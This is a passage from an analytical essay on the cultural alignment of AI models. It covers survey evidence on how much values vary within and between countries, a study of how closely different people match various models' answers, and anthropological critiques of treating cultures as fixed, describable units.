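Researchers can also let the data form the blocs. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected almost 40 million decisions through an online game about a self-driving car that is about to crash. Players chose who should die. For each of 130 countries with at least 100 players, the researchers calculated nine scores, such as how much more often people spared the young than the old. They then used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every country separate and keeps merging the groups whose scores are most alike. Three large clusters emerged:

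- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, along with Kenya and South Africa, as Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* reports.
- The Eastern cluster contains Japan and Taiwan, but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. KQED's *Should self driving cars have ethics* adds Hungary and the Czech Republic.

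Huntington's Confucian, Japanese and Islamic civilizations therefore share a cluster, while France, which he would call Western, joins Latin America. Spain stays with its European neighbours despite its language. Awad and colleagues consider the clusters broadly consistent with the Inglehart–Welzel map, and countries culturally closer to the United States tended to make choices more like Americans' choices (a rank correlation of 0.49). Broad regional patterns exist, but which countries belong together depends partly on the questions asked. A developer who grouped Country A with others based on answers about car crashes would have little reason to trust that grouping on questions about marriage.

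The game also has weaknesses as a survey. Its players chose to take part, and some countries had barely 100 players while one had 448,125. The researchers assigned players to countries by their location, so a student from Jakarta who played in Boston would count toward the United States.

In *Identity and Violence*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objects to classifying people by civilization, whether or not civilizations clash. He argues that theories like Huntington's reduce each person to a single affiliation and leave out the mixture of religions within most countries. In *What clash of civilizations?*, an essay adapted from the book, he uses Bangladesh as an example. Most people in both halves of undivided Pakistan were Muslim, yet the east broke away over language, literature and politics, so grouping them all as Muslim would have hidden the differences that mattered most.

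Sen applies the same criticism to well-meant "dialogue among civilizations", because it also reduces people to one dimension. Cultural alignment has the same problem when it treats someone, even respectfully, as a member of the wrong group. A developer could answer that any assistant has to group people somehow. Sen would agree up to a point, because he thinks nationality, class, occupation and language can all matter a great deal. He objects to deciding in advance that one of them always matters most.

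### Comparing the units

Each way of grouping people picks up some influences on their values and misses others.

| Unit | What it captures | Whom it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Law, schooling and national politics | Stateless peoples, diasporas, border regions and countries never surveyed |
| Civilizational bloc | Long shared history across several countries | Religious minorities, and whole countries that differ from their neighbours |
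| Language | Shared media and shared words for family and duty | People who use a second language online, and countries that share a language but not an outlook |
| Religion | Rites, teachings and communities that cross borders | Doubters, converts and rival schools within a faith |
| Class | Money, education and the practical freedom to leave home | People whose income and social standing don't match, or whose society ranks people differently |
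| Generation | Change over time | Traditional young people and their more liberal elders |

Setting AI values by country obscures the views of stateless peoples such as the Kurds. Most Kurds live in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, so their answers, where surveys reach them at all, are split among four national averages. People near a border may also have more in common with the next town across it than with their own capital. Countries never surveyed, such as North Korea, have no average to match. A developer might use a bloc's average instead, which would give North Koreans "Confucian" values that researchers had worked out from other people's answers.

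Religion crosses borders, but people who share a religion can hold very different values. Sen compares two Muslim emperors of Mughal India, Akbar, who protected religious minorities, and Aurangzeb, who persecuted non-Muslims. Values also differ between generations. The World Values Survey finds that as populations become richer and better educated, their descendants become more secular and care more about self-expression, so a national average can be a poor guide to the values of the young. Class differences are easy to overlook because the internet users who supply much of the data tend to be urban and educated.

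Suppose the 24-year-old woman in Country A grew up in a border district, speaks a minority language with her parents, shares the country's main religion and now works as a nurse in the capital. If she is grouped by nationality, she gets the view of the 70%. Her language community includes cousins across the border, who may see marriage differently. Her generation may favour free choice while her parents' generation favours obedience. Her wages also give her options that many women her age don't have.

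Combining all these groups soon exhausts the data. Take a survey of 1,200 adults, half of them women. If a fifth of the women are under 30, and a tenth of those speak the minority language, 12 people are left. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the proportion who give an answer and n is the number of people asked. When opinion is evenly split, the margin is about 3 percentage points for 1,200 people and 28 points for 12. The narrower group resembles her more closely, but the survey can say almost nothing about what its members think.

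But the assistant doesn't need to choose one group for the whole conversation. Her country determines which marriage law applies. Her religion bears on whether the ceremony would be religiously valid, and its authorities may disagree about that. Her parents' reaction depends more on their own district and generation than on hers. The assistant can ask her which of these ties should weigh most in her decision.

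## Measuring how much people differ within and between countries

The best defence of national targets assumes that states make their inhabitants more alike. If they do, people from the same country should give noticeably more similar answers than people from different countries. Many social scientists doubt this and argue that people differ more within countries than between them. That is true for almost every survey question, but it proves less than it seems to, because the majorities in two countries can still disagree.

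### The between-country share

The between-country share is the proportion of all variation in an answer that comes from differences between country averages:

share = between-country variance / (between-country variance + within-country variance)

Variance is the average squared distance from a mean. Between-country variance compares each country's average with the average of all the countries, while within-country variance compares each person with their own country's average. Psychologists usually call the share of total variance that is between countries an intraclass correlation. It is 0% if every country has the same average, and 100% if people in the same country always agree but the countries' averages differ. Saying that people differ more within countries than between them means that this share is below 50%.

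Suppose differences between countries account for 10% of the variance in answers to some question, and set the total variance at 1. Take two countries whose averages are two between-country standard deviations apart (a standard deviation is the square root of a variance). This is a wide gap, since only about one pair of countries in six would be further apart if country averages follow a normal curve.

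1. The between-country standard deviation is √0.10 = 0.316, and the within-country one is √0.90 = 0.949.
2. The two averages therefore differ by 2 × 0.316 = 0.632.
3. Measured in within-country standard deviations, the gap is 0.632 / 0.949 = 0.67.

If answers in both countries follow normal curves, the curves overlap by about 74%. Even with two countries this far apart, a random person from the higher-scoring country would outscore a random person from the lower-scoring one only about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries didn't differ.

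When the answer is yes or no, two countries can differ a lot even if the between-country share of the variance is small. Suppose 70% of people in Country A favour obedience, 30% in Country B do, and the two countries have equal weight. The variance of a yes/no answer is p(1 − p), where p is the proportion who say yes, so it is 0.21 within each country and 0.25 for both together. The remaining 0.04 is the variance between the countries, which is 0.04 / 0.25, or 16%, of the total.

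Eighty-four percent of the variation lies within the two countries, even though most people in one reject what most people in the other believe. An assistant that followed each country's average view would tell the 24-year-old woman to obey in Country A and to choose for herself in Country B. Someone who knew only the 84% figure might expect the same advice to satisfy both majorities.

### What the surveys show

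The psychologists Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, asked how far people's value priorities depend on their country. A value priority is the importance someone gives to a broad aim, such as security, achievement or independence. They used three sets of data, each of which measures values differently:

- the Schwartz Value Survey, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
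- the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries
- the WVS, with 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries

In all three, people across countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most. Values related to autonomy, close relationships and competence ranked high nearly everywhere, and people largely agreed about them. Fischer and Schwartz conclude that the data refute strong claims that culture determines values.

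Such a result could be misleading for two reasons. People may judge themselves against their neighbours, which would hide real differences between countries. A fairly strict father in a very strict country, for example, might describe himself as easygoing. Or people in some countries may favour the ends of a scale, whatever the question, while people in others favour the middle. Fischer and Schwartz tested both explanations and ruled them out.

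Conformity values were the one exception. If a culture is a system of shared meanings, the members of a society should agree on its values and differ from other societies on them. Only conformity values came close to that pattern. In Schwartz's theory, conformity includes obedience and honouring one's parents, so this exception is closely related to the dilemma in Country A. That gives a developer some reason to think that the country matters more for this woman's question than for most questions about values.

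The between-country share also varies widely by topic. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, note that earlier researchers had estimated culture's influence at anywhere from 2% to 36%, and suggest asking instead which parts of life it influences. They calculated the between-country share for 243 items in the seventh wave of the WVS, which covered 87,882 people in 59 countries, and asked 20 independent judges to sort items into topics. The table gives the average share for six groups of items, and what each share would imply for two countries as far apart as those in the worked example.

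| Topic | Between-country share | Overlap of the two countries | Chance that a person from the higher country scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 9% | 75% | 67% |
| Economic values | 13% | 70% | 71% |
| Corruption, migration | 17% each | 65% | 74% |
| Religion | 26% | 55% | 80% |
| Sexuality | 31% | 50% | 83% |

Even on sexuality, more than two thirds of the variation lies within countries, and the share between countries was not close to 50% on any topic. But that share differs so much by topic that a single figure for "culture's effect on values" would be too high for science and far too low for sexual morality. Fischer and Schwartz's data fit the same pattern, since Palikot and colleagues report that the between-country share in those data is about 25% for being devout.

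Earlier work with a different questionnaire supports the same conclusion. Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural differences in a global “survey of world views”*, compared people in 33 countries, most of them students, on a wide range of psychological measures. The largest differences were in matters such as religiosity, ethnocentrism, and family roles and living arrangements, rather than in values, which cross-cultural psychologists study most. Students may resemble one another across borders more than their parents do, so these differences are probably at least as large in the general population.

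It is hard to say how much the marriage question divides countries. Differences between countries account for less than 10% of the variation, on average, in the WVS items on which qualities children should learn, including obedience, and people nearly everywhere say that family is important. Yet family roles were among the largest differences Saucier and colleagues found, and conformity was the exception in Fischer and Schwartz's results. These findings are compatible, because two people can both call family very important and still disagree about whether a father may veto a wedding. Questions about concrete conduct seem to divide countries more than questions about broad aims, but a developer would need data on marriage itself to be sure that it fits this pattern.

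The between-country share also depends on which countries are sampled. If a survey drops the countries with unusual averages, the between-country variance falls, while people within the remaining countries disagree as much as before. When Palikot and colleagues added the European Values Study, which brought in many more Western countries, the new pattern of shares correlated only 0.60 with the old one. Each share is therefore specific to the question and the countries surveyed, and a figure from Europe may not hold for the world.

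Countries can look even more alike when researchers compare many topics at once. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) compared what fraction of people took the "for" side on topics such as work, family and religion in countries where people speak Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese. Most pairs of countries correlated at between 0.7 and 0.95, so a cause that is popular in one tends to be popular in the others. But a correlation ignores overall levels, so two countries could correlate perfectly even if support for every cause were 20 points lower in one of them. Rystrøm and colleagues don't conclude that the countries share a culture, because they think that every culture contains a variety of stances and that cultures differ in how many people take each one. They give the example of abortion, which some Danes oppose but which is much less contentious in Denmark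 than in the United States.

### Why national averages are reliable anyway

*On “Nationology”* (Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest defence of nations as units of culture. Welzel is one of the two designers of the cultural map and, according to the survey association's notice of the paper (Welzel, 2021, *Nationology*), a vice-president of the association that runs the WVS. The paper accepts that individuals vary a great deal but denies that this counts against nations. It argues that culture is by definition collective, so studying differences between individuals is the wrong way to look for it.

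Akaliyski and colleagues compare a national culture to a gravitational field that pulls people towards a central tendency as they grow up. Subcultures also pull on people, but stay within the nation's orbit. In World Values Survey data, people's values formed concentric circles around their own nation's centre, and groups from five large countries formed distinct national clusters. Ethnicity, language, religion and other social categories explained almost no additional variance once nation was accounted for.

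The argument relies on what they call the "miracle of aggregation". When a researcher averages many people's answers, individual quirks and errors cancel out and whatever the people have in common remains. A standard formula shows how quickly this happens. If s is the between-country share and n is the number of people surveyed in each country, the reliability of the country averages is

reliability = ns / (1 + (n − 1)s)

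Reliability here means the proportion of the variation among the measured country averages that reflects real differences between countries rather than chance in who was interviewed. If differences between countries make up 10% of the total variation, reliability is 0.10 with one person interviewed per country, 0.53 with ten and 0.99 with 1,200, the sample size planned for South Korea. In the worked example, the gap of 0.67 within-country standard deviations would have a margin of error of about 0.08 if each country had a simple random sample of 1,200. Real surveys use more complicated samples, so their margins are somewhat larger.

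National averages can therefore be reliable even when only a small share of the variation lies between countries, because the share measures how well a country predicts one person's answer, while reliability measures how well a survey estimates the country's average. The stability of the cultural map over four decades is evidence of reliability, but a developer can infer very little from it about how much any two Thais or any two Finns agree.

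The same arithmetic helps to explain one of Akaliyski and colleagues' main results, that nations account for most of the variation once individual values have been averaged by town or region. Suppose that 10% of the variation in an answer lies between nations, 5% between towns in the same nation and 85% between people in the same town. Averaging the answers of 100 people from each town cuts the third amount from 85 to 0.85 but leaves the other two at 10 and 5. The nations' share therefore rises from 10% to 63% without any change in people's answers.

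That is a sound way to find out whether towns in the same country resemble each other, but a poor way to find out whether their inhabitants do. Akaliyski and colleagues describe what averaging removes as random noise and arbitrary variation. Some of it is, because people misread questions or answer carelessly, but averaging removes considered convictions just as thoroughly. If the 30% in Country A who reject obedience are spread evenly across its towns, every town will average 70%, and the comparison won't show the dissent.

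The finding that ethnic, linguistic and religious groups add little needs similar care. Explained variance depends on a group's size as well as on how different its members are. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of a country and its average lies one standard deviation from the majority's, a wider gap than the one between the two countries in the worked example. Membership in the minority would still explain only about 4.5% of the variation in that country, because 95% of the people aren't in it. In a worldwide analysis the figure would be smaller still. So the finding is a good reason to doubt that religion or language could replace the nation as a general unit, but it can't show that minorities share the national outlook.

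A measure that uses the whole spread of answers avoids some of these problems. *Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020) introduces a scale that can measure cultural distance from any population. The paper mainly measures distance from the United States, because so much psychological research uses American participants, but also from China. The scale adapts the fixation index, which population geneticists use to measure how far two populations differ in their gene variants, by replacing genes with survey questions and variants with answers. It uses 145 WVS items about traits that people can acquire from one another.

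For a single question, the distance between two countries is (H − h) / H. H is the chance that two people chosen at random from the pooled countries give different answers, and h is the same chance within each country, averaged across the two. For Countries A and B, H is 0.50 and h is 0.42, so the distance is 0.16. This matches the earlier 16% because, on a yes/no question, the index is the between-country share for one pair of countries.

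The fixation index has an advantage over map distances, which compare averages, when a question has more than two possible answers. A country where everyone answers 5 has the same average as one split evenly between 1 and 9, but the index puts them 0.60 apart if each option counts as a separate category. The index would therefore suit a developer with a distribution target. However, it compares only two populations at a time, and two countries equally far from the United States may be far from each other.

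### How well country predicts a person's match with a model

Research on cultural alignment also has to explain how closely each person's answers match a model's. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) studied this in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, using the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They chose 47 questions about values and opinions. Some concern trust, climate change, the European Union, gender equality or gay rights, and one asks whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn. Another 21 form a short version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents say how much they resemble a person who, for example, cares about tradition or wants to be rich.

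The researchers put the questions to ten models (in two cases the same model with different reasoning settings) from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. They asked each question 20 times in English, gave no country or persona, and took each model's most frequent answer. Then they dropped questions that at least one model never answered. For the rest, they scored the match between a person and a model:

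match on one question = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

If a person chooses 2 on a five-option question and the model chooses 4, the match is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A person's alignment score with a model is the average match over all the questions. Across all respondents, the average score ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 and one version of Mistral Medium 3.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. These averages are a weak basis for ranking models, partly because a model that favours middle options can never be very far from anyone's answers. When the researchers resampled the models' answers, the differences between groups of people changed less than the overall averages did.

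Swedes matched the models best and Bulgarians worst. The gap between them, 0.090, was wider than the gap between any two groups on any of the 15 social variables. Of these variables, religious denomination had the largest gap, 0.051 between Protestants and Muslims. People who found it easy to live on their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who found it hardest, and better-educated people also scored higher. Women scored about 0.01 higher than men. The models thus best match Europeans who are prosperous, well educated and not very religious, which the usual country-by-country comparison can't show.

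Some countries have more graduates or more Muslims than others, so country and social position are connected. Wightman and colleagues therefore tried to predict each person's alignment score from country alone, from the 15 social variables alone, and from both. They fitted each prediction to nine tenths of the respondents, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this ten times. Country alone explained 7.3% of the variance in scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. For every model, country alone explained about as much of the variance as all 15 social variables together, or more.

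Combining the two explained much more of the variance than either did alone, from 27.8% (for DeepSeek V4) to 42.8% (for Claude Opus 4.7). Each therefore supplies information that the other lacks. But a respondent's country, age group, religion, education, income, occupation and ten other facts together still explained less than half of the variation in how well respondents matched a model.

The gaps between countries probably don't just reflect their different mixes of people. It's unlikely, for example, that Swedes match the models better than Bulgarians merely because Sweden has more graduates. To test this, the researchers reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social composition. A Bulgarian whose profile is rare in Bulgaria but common in Europe, for instance, would count for more. If composition explained the gaps, the country averages should have moved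 closer together, but they barely did. Their standard deviation fell by between 1% and 15%, depending on the model, and for six of the ten models the fall was too small to distinguish from no change. The reweighting was imperfect, especially for religion, and it can't correct for social differences that the survey didn't record.

When the researchers used only the 21 questions about basic values, country alone explained much less than before for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, both in absolute terms and compared with the social variables. Country remained far ahead of the social variables only for Claude Opus 4.6. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about practical issues may mainly capture a country's political climate and media. The basic value questions lack that content, but two people who agree that tradition matters can look alike on them even if they disagree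 about whether gay couples may adopt.

All of these percentages are shares of the variance in how closely people match a model, not of the variance in their values, and the two shares can be very different. Suppose a model answers 3 on a five-option question, everyone in one country answers 1, and everyone in another answers 5. Country explains all of the variation in the answers but none of the variation in the match, because everyone is two steps away from the model. In the results, country explained almost four times as much of the variance in people's match with Claude Opus 4.6 as in their match with Mistral Large, even though the people and their answers were the same.

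The percentages also cannot be compared with the shares for single WVS questions. An alignment score averages dozens of answers, which cancels out some of the error from careless answers and makes the remaining differences easier to predict. The score also gives weight to topics on which the models take a firm position. Most of the models either supported gay rights or refused to answer, so respondents with traditional views on gay rights lost points. Countries differ especially widely on sexual morality.

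Akaliyski and colleagues found that social categories add almost nothing to what nation already predicts, while Wightman and colleagues found that they add a good deal to what country predicts. The results differ partly because the two teams predicted different things. Wightman and colleagues' European study also covers a narrower range of countries, which leaves less for country to explain. A developer in Europe who wants to know whom a model serves badly should look at both country and social categories, as Wightman and colleagues did. Nobody knows yet whether the two matter in the same proportion in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

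### Which version of the claim holds

In the World Values Survey (WVS) data, people's answers vary more within countries than between them on every topic, including religion and sexuality. Like any such comparison, this assumes that the questions mean much the same thing everywhere. National averages can still be meaningful, since a sample of ordinary size can estimate them with almost no sampling error. Countries can also still differ substantially, since two countries can have opposite majorities on a question even when only 16% of the variance is between countries.

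How well a person's country predicts their answer depends on the question. It is a poor guide to their basic values, their views of science or how important family is to them. For religion and sexual morality, it is a useful but often misleading clue. A developer choosing a default for users the assistant knows nothing about should therefore check how much of the variation on the particular question lies between countries, rather than rely on a country's position on a map that combines ten questions.

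In Country A, a guess that a random adult favours obedience will be right seven times in ten. But the assistant advises only people who have a reason to ask, and a woman who wants to know whether she may marry against her parents' wishes is probably less inclined to obey than most. If people who reject obedience are three times as likely to ask the question as people who accept it, they make up 56% of those who ask, though they are only 30% of adults.

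## Whether cultures have boundaries and contents that can be written down

A survey of Country A's values assumes that Country A has a culture to survey. Many anthropologists doubt this, although their discipline did much to spread the idea that humanity divides into cultures. *Undoing the 'Package Picture' of Cultures*, by the philosopher Uma Narayan, criticises the same idea, which treats each culture as a sealed package with its own contents.

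The critics make three claims: cultures have no sharp boundaries, their members don't all share the same content, and that content changes and is open to dispute. Someone could accept one of these claims without the others. People on a remote island could have a clear boundary and still disagree about most things, and a tradition could keep the same rules for centuries even if it was hard to say where it ended and neighbouring traditions began.

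### Where one culture stops and another starts

Gupta and Ferguson's *Beyond "Culture"* (1992) starts from the world map, which shows countries as separate blocks of colour. People tend to read it as a map of cultures too, so that a tourist visits India to see "Indian culture". This reading fails for anyone who lives on a border or keeps crossing one. Gupta and Ferguson give the example of farm workers who spend half of each year in Mexico and half in the United States. They don't think the terms "subcultures" and "multicultural" help, because both keep the idea of distinct cultures and just fit several into one country.

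They also reject the usual story of how cultures meet, in which peoples develop separately and later come into contact. They argue that trade, conquest and migration connected people all along, and that many differences between groups grew out of those connections.

Gupta and Ferguson's main example is the !Kung, a San-speaking people of the Kalahari desert. Marjorie Shostak's *Nisa* (1981), a widely admired life story of a !Kung woman, presented the !Kung as one of the last traditional hunter-gatherer societies, isolated until the twentieth century. Gupta and Ferguson prefer the account of the anthropologist Edwin Wilmsen, who found that San-speaking people had dealt with other groups for as long as there is evidence and had often kept cattle. In his view, they seemed to have no classes because they were the lowest class of a larger society. Their way of life was largely the poverty of people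 who had lost their property over two centuries, though visitors thought it was ancient.

Other Kalahari specialists, including Richard Lee, disputed Wilmsen's history and argued that some groups had stayed largely independent. The case is therefore better evidence that outsiders can mistake recent poverty for ancient culture than it is evidence that no group was ever isolated. A language model trained on books like *Nisa* could easily repeat the mistake.

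Boundaries still matter to people. Gupta and Ferguson observe that attachment to a homeland often grows stronger as real places become more mixed, and that immigration laws help keep places different. But values needn't change at a guarded border. The woman in Country A may share many of her values with her cousins on the other side.

### Whether members share one content

In "Writing Against Culture" (1991), the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod argued against the idea that the members of a culture share its content. She had begun fieldwork with the Awlad 'Ali Bedouin of Egypt's Western Desert in 1978, according to Ava Sheedy's profile *Lila Abu-Lughod* (2023).

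Abu-Lughod objects to sentences like "the Bongo-Bongo are polygynous". To write one, an anthropologist has to merge what many people said and did, which erases their doubts, quarrels and changes of mind. The group then seems to think as one and to differ from the reader more than its members do. She would rather ask how one man and his three wives live with the arrangement and argue about it, in a Bedouin community she had known for a decade.

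Surveys can count disagreement between people, but in her fieldwork she also found contradictions within the same person. Bedouin individuals talked about their relationships in terms of honour and modesty in some settings, but expressed vulnerability and attachment in poetry. They could also attribute a single death to stupidity, a relative's actions, the evil eye, fate and the will of God.

If people in Country A are similar, the 70% figure may not separate people who believe in obedience from people who don't. A mother might tell an interviewer that daughters should obey, then tell her own daughter that she had once wanted to marry someone else. A distribution target would include only what she told the interviewer. Fieldwork in one community can't show how common this is, but it does show that even a perfect count of people's answers could be a poor record of their values.

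Abu-Lughod has a political objection too. She calls culture "the essential tool for making other", meaning that anthropologists use it to set the people they study apart from themselves. She grants that the concept improved on race, because people learn a culture and can change it. In practice, though, writers often treat cultural differences as almost equally fixed, and she suspects that separating groups usually leads to ranking them. She proposes three alternatives:

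- **Discourse and practice.** Anthropologists can study what people say and do in particular settings without assuming that it all fits together. She warns that these terms could themselves become synonyms for culture.
- **Connections.** They can trace a community's links with the rest of the world, including the history that brought an anthropologist there.
- **Ethnographies of the particular.** They can tell the stories of particular individuals at a particular time and place.

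She wanted such stories to complement other kinds of anthropology rather than replace them. A developer could borrow the approach by collecting accounts of how particular families in Country A settled a disputed marriage. These accounts would teach an assistant more about what might happen to the woman than the 70% figure would, though they wouldn't show how common each outcome is.

### Who picked the tradition

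A description of a culture can also mistake one moment, or one side of an argument, for the tradition itself. In *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998), Narayan compares fixed ideas about cultures with fixed ideas about women. Feminists had learned not to generalise about "all women", but many now generalised about "Indian women" or "Western culture". She adds that some cultural relativists rely on the same fixed ideas about cultures.

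Someone has to choose which practices go into such a picture. One example is sati, the burning of a widow on her husband's funeral pyre. Narayan draws on the historian Lata Mani's study of the debate over sati in colonial India. British officials who were considering a ban asked Brahmin scholars what the Hindu scriptures required, and so gave certain texts and their interpreters authority over what counted as tradition. Sati became a symbol of Indian culture even though most Hindu widows never died this way and Indian reformers such as Rammohun Roy campaigned against it.

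The survey answers in Country A could have a similar origin. Suppose that elopement was an accepted way to marry in the woman's district until officials recorded local custom by asking the heads of the leading families for the rule. Three generations later, most people may sincerely regard parental consent as their oldest tradition. The survey would record their belief correctly, but an assistant that told the woman her people had always married with parental consent would be wrong.

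This history doesn't show that all descriptions of values go out of date quickly, as the stability of the Inglehart–Welzel map suggests.

### Winks, twitches and survey answers

Writing down a culture is also difficult because the same behaviour can mean different things. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) recounts an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. One boy's eyelid twitches, another boy winks at a friend, and a third mocks the wink by copying it. A camera would record the same movement each time. A "thin description" reports the movement, while a "thick description" explains what the person was doing and how others would understand it.

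The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made thick description central to his discipline and applied it to cockfights in Bali. A thin description would include two birds with metal spurs and a crowd of gamblers. Geertz saw that the men were also staking their status and showing their loyalties, which is why some bet a substantial part of a year's income. An economist who looked only at the odds might conclude the bettors were irrational.

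A survey answer is thin in the same sense. Two parents in Country A may both agree that adult children should obey them about marriage, but one means that a daughter should listen respectfully before she decides, and the other means that he may forbid the wedding. The survey counts both in the 70%.

However, thick description doesn't solve the problem that members of a culture may not share its contents. Abu-Lughod complains that anthropologists who interpret meanings have often replaced generalisations about behaviour with generalisations about meaning. A rich account of what cockfights mean to "the Balinese" still attributes the same meanings to everyone, including women, who didn't take part in them.

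### Bringing the critique to AI

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, apply Geertz's idea to language models. They argue that most developers never define what they are aligning a model with. Developers collect facts and survey answers, label them by nationality or religion, and hope that cultural understanding will follow. Orlowski and colleagues compare culture to a fractal, a shape that shows new detail however closely one looks, so they expect no amount of data to complete the picture. They set three conditions that cultural alignment must meet:

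1. The model needs an internal representation of a limited cultural context, chosen to suit its intended use.
2. It must be able to produce "thick outputs", answers that convey layers of meaning as well as correct facts.
3. Its answer must fit the context and intent behind the user's own words.

For the woman in Country A, the context might be marriage negotiations in her district. To give a thick answer, the assistant would have to recognise that her father's "do as you like" may be a refusal. To meet the third condition, it would have to work out what she means when she asks whether she "may" marry. She could be asking whether the law allows it, whether her religion allows it or whether her parents will forgive her.

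Orlowski and colleagues conclude that a model can be culturally aligned only within a particular conversation, not in general. If so, a single score for how well a model matches a country measures the wrong thing. They recommend studying real conversations and asking users from different backgrounds for their reactions.

They offer an argument but no experiment, and the argument has a weak point. An earlier version, *Taming Cultural Fractals*, gives "Vietnamese family dynamics" as an example of a suitably narrow context, but Vietnam has about 100 million people, and their family dynamics presumably differ. It also proposes that trained raters reward culturally grounded answers. Whoever teaches those raters what counts as grounded will need a description of the culture.

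In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) argue that cultural alignment should be a two-way process between people and AI systems. What people value depends on the kind of system, so someone may trust medical AI but oppose military AI. Using a system may also change what they value. The paper therefore recommends that developers ask which values matter to people for each use and let users shape how the system applies them.

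Their experiment tests only how the form of a question affects the model. They gave GPT-4o 72 two-option questions and told it to answer as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. It either picked an option, reasoned first and then picked, or wrote something open-ended such as an editorial or a social media post. The researchers compared the split in its answers with the split among people in each country, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

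| Country | Picks an option | Reasons first | Writes freely | Free answers that fit neither option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 29% |
| China | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 40% |
| Japan | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 31% |
| India | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 32% |

Reasoning first gave the best match in every country, but the differences are small and the margins of error overlap. The share of unclassifiable answers, in the last column, matters more. It was under 2% when the model had to pick an option and roughly a third when it could write freely. The researchers left those answers out of the scores, so the scores for free writing cover only the answers that took a side. Some of the excluded answers may have been evasive and others sensibly balanced, but a two-option test reveals little about either kind. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone's values changed,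 and Bravansky and colleagues rely on other people's work for that claim.

Schmer-Galunder goes furthest and questions whether values can be targets at all. Developers assume that they can infer values from behaviour and put numbers on them, that the numbers capture what matters, and that a model should maximise them. Gift-giving shows what such numbers can miss. In many societies, a gift creates a duty to give something back later, and repaying it at once turns it into a sale. A record of the goods exchanged could make the gift and the sale look the same.

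Schmer-Galunder admits that anthropology developed in the service of colonial rule and that anthropologists imposed their categories on the people they studied. But *Culture in the Code* contrasts a Western idea of the separate individual with the "relational" persons of most other societies, citing Papua New Guinea and Ubuntu philosophy in Africa as examples. Narayan warned against this kind of contrast. Many Europeans define themselves by their families, and the woman in Country A may want to decide for herself.

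### When the description changes the people

An inaccurate description may also become more accurate because people adapt to it. In Country A, that could happen in five steps.

1. Researchers survey the country and record that its people believe adult children should obey their parents about marriage.
2. A developer trains the assistant to match that description.
3. The assistant repeats it to people in Country A, as advice or as a statement of what people like them believe.
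4. Some users come to agree or give way. Others use the description to judge their relatives, as when the woman's parents show her the assistant's answer as proof that good daughters obey.
5. Fewer people voice disagreement, so the next survey and the next set of training texts show more support for obedience than before.

Suppose one in ten of the remaining dissenters gave way each year and nobody moved in the other direction. After five years, the share who reject obedience would fall from 30% to about 18% (0.30 × 0.9⁵). The developer could then cite the 82% support as evidence that the assistant had been right about the country, even though the assistant had helped to produce that support.

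Schmer-Galunder supports a worry of this kind with argument and analogy. One analogy is predictive policing, in which software trained on past records can reproduce the inequalities behind them. Another is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text lose the variety of the original data. Researchers have shown this experimentally, which is evidence for part of the last step, but they studied models rather than people.

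People also adopted or suffered from outsiders' descriptions in older cases. Edward Said, whom Charles Lindholm quotes in *The New Middle Eastern Ethnography*, wrote of the paradox of an Arab who sees himself as the "Arab" of Hollywood films. Abu-Lughod describes how Gandhi's followers appealed to a spiritual India against a materialist West. They kept a colonial stereotype but treated it as a compliment. In *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?*, she examines how Americans used the image of "the Muslim woman" to justify intervention in Afghanistan. These cases make the third and fourth steps believable, but they don't show that a chatbot has the same effect or how large it would be.

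A direct test would follow people who use such an assistant, and similar people who don't, and check whether the users' views move towards the description of their culture. Neither Schmer-Galunder nor Bravansky and colleagues ran this test. Users' views could also move away from the description, since some people might rebel against a machine that told them what their culture believed.

### Crude portraits and any portrait at all

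Many of these objections apply only to crude descriptions. A developer can date a description, report disagreements, include the history of a custom and ask what people mean by "obey". Readers of *Nisa* who wanted to understand the !Kung needed a better history of the Kalahari, and Wilmsen tried to write one.

More detail won't answer every objection. If Orlowski and colleagues are right that cultural meaning depends on the particular exchange, no stored description can contain it. Abu-Lughod regards generalisation as the language of experts who stand outside the lives they describe, and a longer report would only give them more authority. A more accurate description could even strengthen the feedback effect, because people have more reason to believe it.

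Still, it would be hard to say anything about a society without generalising. Abu-Lughod generalises too, when she links Islamic talk of God's will with Bedouin men and funeral laments with women. *(How) Can one conduct research “against culture”?* (2010), a blog post about her essay, compares culture to a language. Learners study the standard form and then discover that nobody speaks it exactly. Studying it still helps them, but they would be foolish to correct the locals. Some philosophers also argue that a culture can be real even if its members differ.

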